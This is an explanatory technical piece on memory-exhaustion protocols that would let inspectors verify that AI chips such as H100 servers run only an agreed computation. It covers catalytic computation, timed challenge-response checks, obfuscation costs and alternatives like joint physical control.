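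In the simplest model, the prover has a computer with S bits of memory and the verifier has one with 100S bits. The prover's computer is a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and changes one memory cell at a time. In the timeless version, the verifier sends one message at the start of the period and the prover sends one back at the end. In the timed version, the prover's machine runs at f steps a second, and a link between the two sides carries B bits a second. They exchange messages throughout the period, and the verifier can report a prover who answers late.

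A more realistic model gives the prover a GPU, a CPU and a disk. By the author's rounded figures, an H100 server has 100 gigabytes of HBM, which the GPU reads at about 3,000 gigabytes a second, and 1,000 gigabytes of disk, which can send the GPU 10 gigabytes a second. The verifier's link carries 0.1 gigabytes a second. The author mentions a model with many GPUs but does not develop it, so the theory does not yet cover clusters.

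### Memory exhaustion protocols

A memory exhaustion protocol is an interaction between a prover P and a verifier V over a set period, after which V either reports P for a violation or does not. Let C be the permitted computation and L a class of problems that the protocol does not try to exclude. The protocol is L-secure if, for every problem C* outside L other than C,

Pr[V reports P, if P computes C* at any point during the protocol] ≥ 0.99.

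A smaller L makes the guarantee stronger. The author calls a protocol L-great if it is L-secure, never reports an honest prover, and at most doubles the time or memory that C needs, apart from a fixed start-up overhead. Doubling the time would still halve a commercial operator's output.

The author finds the security condition too strict. To run a language model, a chip has to calculate the values in the middle layers before the answer. Calculating those values is a different problem from calculating the answer, and it may lie outside L. Taken literally, the condition would then require the verifier to report a prover for running the permitted model in the ordinary way. A protocol could avoid this by hiding the middle-layer values from the prover, but inspectors have little reason to care whether the prover sees them. The author has not found a better condition.

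### Proving that nothing is running

The first case is a prover who has promised to run nothing at all. Inspectors could check this promise by feeling whether the chips are hot, but the case shows how the proof works. In the timeless model, the verifier sends the prover 0.99S random bits at the start and asks for them back at the end.

For a 100-gigabyte chip, this means 99 gigabytes of random data. The prover can alter the data in the meantime but has to restore every bit. If it has lost k bits, it can only guess them and succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so losing seven bits reduces its chance of passing to below 1%.

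As in a memory wipe, the prover can't compress the random data, so only 1 gigabyte is left for anything else. At 16 bytes per weight, that gigabyte could hold the training state of a model with about 60 million weights, roughly a thousandth the size of Llama 3.3-70B.

### What a machine can do with borrowed memory

The prover can still use the 99 gigabytes as scratch space if it undoes its changes before the end. This is called catalytic computation, after chemical catalysts, which take part in a reaction and come out unchanged. The author defines Y_ε as the class of problems that a machine can solve with a read-only input of N bits, εN bits of free memory, and (1 − ε)N bits of borrowed memory that it must restore. The author states that the protocol is Y_ε-great for ε = 0.01. The protocol can't exclude catalytic computation, because a prover that restores the data returns exactly what an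 honest prover would.

Memory full of unrelated data can help with a calculation. For example, suppose a program borrows three numbers from that memory, a = 5, b = 7 and c = 2, to multiply x = 3 by y = 4. Other calculations produce x and y, and they can only add their results to a borrowed number or subtract them from it.

| Step | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Add a × b to c | 5 | 7 | 37 |
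| Add x to a | 8 | 7 | 37 |
| Subtract a × b from c | 8 | 7 | −19 |
| Add y to b | 8 | 11 | −19 |
| Add a × b to c | 8 | 11 | 69 |
| Subtract x from a | 5 | 11 | 69 |
| Subtract a × b from c | 5 | 11 | 14 |
| Subtract y from b | 5 | 7 | 14 |

At the end, a and b have their original values and c has risen by 12, which is x × y. The program never stored x or y in free memory. It can use the product in another calculation and later reverse the steps to restore c.

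Buhrman, Cleve and colleagues introduced this model in 2014. They studied machines whose free memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's length and whose borrowed memory is much larger. Such machines can, for example, compute the determinant of a matrix, which theorists think is impossible with the free memory alone, even with random choices (*Collapsing Catalytic Classes*, 2025). *An Operator Approach to Register Programs for Catalytic Computing* (2026) reports that later work added bipartite matching, the problem of pairing members of two groups, such as workers and jobs. *Frontier Space-Time Algorithms Using Only Full Memory* (2026) describes fast catalytic algorithms that are slower than breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a network, by only a power of a logarithm.

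*The Structure of In-Place Space-Bounded Computation* (2025) notes that an error-free randomised algorithm can solve any problem these machines can, in polynomial time on average. A machine with the same amount of empty memory could probably solve much harder problems.

The note's author thinks borrowed memory is "probably not particularly useful" and suggests thinking of Y_ε as whatever fits in the free memory. This seems too dismissive as a theoretical claim, but it is more convincing for hidden AI work. Borrowed memory helps with intermediate steps but can't store a hidden model's weights, which have to fit in the free 1%.

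The read-only input is a bigger concern, because the definition of Y_ε doesn't count it as memory. On a real server, a disk could hold this input. A proof that excludes only problems outside Y_ε might not rule out using a 100-gigabyte model from disk, though this would be slow, since reading the model once takes ten seconds by the author's figures. The disks therefore need to be removed or filled with the verifier's data as well.

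### Random data and damaged data

The prover's task in the protocol is easier than the catalytic machine's task in the theory. A catalytic machine has to restore its borrowed memory whatever it contained, while the prover only has to restore random data, and only with high probability. A prover might therefore be able to solve problems outside Y_ε. According to the note, Sheffield thinks the two tasks are equivalent under reasonable assumptions about how large a circuit some problems require.

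Later work supports this view. *Understanding Robust Catalytic Computing* (Koucký, Mertz and Sami, 2026) studies machines that may restore some starting contents with many errors, as long as the average over all possible contents is only a few. Under a standard assumption about replacing randomness with deterministic computation, these machines solve the same problems as ordinary catalytic ones when the free memory is logarithmic. But these results ignore constant factors, and a factor of ten would turn 1% free memory into 10%.

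Memory chips occasionally flip a bit, so a verifier who never wants to report an honest prover has to tolerate a few errors. In the same paper, Koucký and colleagues cite a theorem that allowing e errors in c bits of borrowed memory is equivalent to adding about e × log c bits of free memory. For 99 gigabytes, log c is about 40, so tolerating 1,000 wrong bits would give the prover roughly 5 kilobytes of free memory, up to a constant factor.

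### Adding a clock

Sending 99 gigabytes over the verifier's link would take over 16 minutes each way by the author's figures, and more than 11 days at 100 kilobytes a second. In the timed model, the verifier therefore sends only a 100-bit seed. The prover expands the seed with a deliberately slow function until the output fills 99% of the memory, much as in a memory wipe.

The verifier then sends one 100-bit challenge after another. The prover expands each challenge into a pattern as long as the stored data, this time using a fast function. It counts the positions where the pattern and the data both have a 1, and replies with 0 if the count is even and 1 if it is odd. For data 1011 and pattern 1101, the count is 2, so the answer is 0. The verifier reports the prover for a wrong answer, or for taking more than twice as long as an honest machine would.

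Each answer depends on about half of the stored bits, chosen at random. A prover who has lost some of them and can't rebuild them in time is right only about half the time, so seven challenges are enough to catch it with probability 99%. A verifier that asked for individual blocks, as in a memory wipe, would need 459 challenges to detect with the same probability that 1% of the data was missing. But to check an answer directly, the verifier has to know all the stored data. The author suggests the prover could instead supply a cryptographic proof that each answer is correct.

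The author describes the protocol as very brittle. Its proof assumes that an honest answer takes exactly as long as sending the next challenge, and the author admits there is no reason to expect this. By the note's figures, a challenge takes about an eighth of a microsecond to send, while reading 99 gigabytes of HBM takes about 30 milliseconds. The author also doubts that Y_ε is the right class and suggests a definition that accounts for time, such as one requiring the prover to have little free memory most of the time.

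If a disk is attached, the time limit must also be too short for the prover to fetch the missing data from it. Fetching one gigabyte takes a tenth of a second, so an honest answer may take at most half that time. The protocol as written probably can't meet this condition on an H100. Its pattern consists of SHA-256 hashes, and filling 99 gigabytes takes about 3 billion of them. Each hash takes well over a thousand simple operations, and the chip's general-purpose units can do at most about 30 trillion a second, so the hashes alone would take at least a tenth of a second. A working version needs a pattern that takes less computation or, as the author recommends, a test based on matrix multiplication.

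### Disguising a permitted computation

An honest prover running a real program has to change its memory all the time, so the verifier can't simply ask for the original data back. The author's solution is to make the program's own data look random to the prover. The verifier picks a secret permutation π, a reversible scrambling of small blocks of memory, and sends the prover scrambled blocks that fill 99% of the memory. If U is the rule for one step of the program, the verifier also sends a disguised program that computes

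x ↦ π(U(π⁻¹(x))).

This program unscrambles a block, performs one step and scrambles the result. Suppose the blocks are single digits, the step adds 1, and π turns 3 into 8 and 4 into 1. The prover sees an 8 become a 1 and does not learn that the program counted from 3 to 4.

At the end, the prover returns the contents of its memory, possibly with a short proof that every step was correct. The data looks random to the prover throughout, so the prover can't compress it to make room for something else. The prover could delete the data and recompute it later only if it kept the starting contents, which are just as large. The author conjectures that this protocol is also Y_ε-great for ε = 0.01. It would hide the intermediate values too, as the strict security condition requires.

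All the blocks initially contain zeros, so if π scrambled them identically, the prover could store one copy in place of the rest. The scrambling would therefore have to depend on each block's position, and probably on the step number. The author expects to need some extra randomness of this kind but has not specified it.

### Why obfuscation makes the scheme impractical

The scheme works only if the prover can run the disguised program but cannot extract π from it. Cryptographers call such a disguise obfuscation. In its ideal form, virtual black-box obfuscation, the program reveals only what anyone could learn by giving it inputs and looking at the outputs. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) reports that the researchers who formalised this idea also proved that it is impossible in general. The note's author assumes virtual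 black-box obfuscation anyway, but thinks a weaker form, indistinguishability obfuscation, would probably be enough.

The weaker form, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees only that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. This may still be enough to protect π. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) cites a proof by Goldwasser and Rothblum that efficient indistinguishability obfuscation is the best possible kind, meaning that the obfuscated program reveals no more than any other program of similar size that does the same job. If some such program keeps π hidden, the obfuscated one will too, but no one has shown that such a program exists for the scheme.

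Obfuscation of this kind exists in theory. In 2020, Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to build it from well-studied assumptions, though Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Achieve ‘Crown Jewel’ of Cryptography* (2020) described their protocol as far from ready for real applications. The overhead has fallen since the first designs. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* reports that one early line of work expanded a program of size s to about s^10.92, later reduced to s⁵. At s⁵, a program of 1,000 elements would still grow to 10¹⁵ elements. With a 2025 method, the obfuscated program's size grows only slightly faster than the original's if there is a short proof that the programs being compared are equivalent. Another 2025 design, Diamond iO, replaces expensive layers of encryption with matrix operations.

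These growth rates leave out constant factors, which matter for a protocol that is allowed to at most double the running time. As an illustration, if obfuscation multiplied the arithmetic of a 70-billion-weight model by a million, an H100 would need over a minute for each token.

The author therefore suggests looking for a disguise that takes less computation and handles only the operations in a neural network. Matrix multiplication is the easier part. If the prover stores x + r instead of x, where r is a secret random vector, multiplying by a weight matrix W gives Wx + Wr. The verifier can calculate Wr separately, so it still knows how the result is disguised. Steps such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, are harder. If x = −3 and r = 5, the correct result is 0, but applying the ReLU to the disguised value gives 2, and subtracting r from that gives −3. The scheme needs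 a way to carry the disguise through such steps without revealing x.

### How much is proved

| Case | Status in the note |
|---|---|
| No computation, timeless model | Proposition with a sketched proof that relies on unproven assumptions about circuits |
| No computation, timed model | Short proof that assumes a suitable slow function and convenient timings |
| No computation, GPU server with a disk | Conditions to meet, but no proof |
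| Any permitted computation, timeless model | Conjecture |
| Any permitted computation, GPU server with a disk | Expected to follow by similar methods, but not worked out |

No one seems to have proved the conjecture or built the general scheme since. Monfared and colleagues ran a residency test on an H100, but it filled only part of the chip's memory and did not use this protocol. Other researchers have chosen different goals. The note credits Daniel Reuter and Luke Marks with the idea of exhausting memory. Reuter later worked on *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, whose method does not require the memory to be full.

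### Technicians in Greenland

The author doubts that the problem of software-only verification of inference is worth solving in its present form, because there are simpler ways to get the same result. For example, all the GPUs could go to a data centre in Greenland, where an American and a Chinese technician would together set up each one to run the agreed model. The chips could also be switched off, or a trusted party could control the software. The author thinks the top priority should be to find out whether any problem needs a software-only proof, and asks for a list of precise properties that inspectors might want to verify.

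The case for continuing is strongest where a government refuses joint control. It may not want to move its chips abroad or let a rival's technicians configure them, particularly if its armed forces use them. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that the rules China, the United States and others could agree on will depend largely on what they can verify, and that robust verification matters especially if an agreement makes no exception for military AI. Joint set-up also doesn't ensure that nobody changes a server after the technicians leave. A cryptographic protocol could keep testing the server in place.

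Governments that refuse joint control could instead use network taps and memory wipes, which don't require it either and are much closer to working than a cryptographic protocol. A cryptographic protocol would also still require inspections, because the proofs rely on a known value for the machine's total memory, S, and inspectors would have to visit the site to count it.
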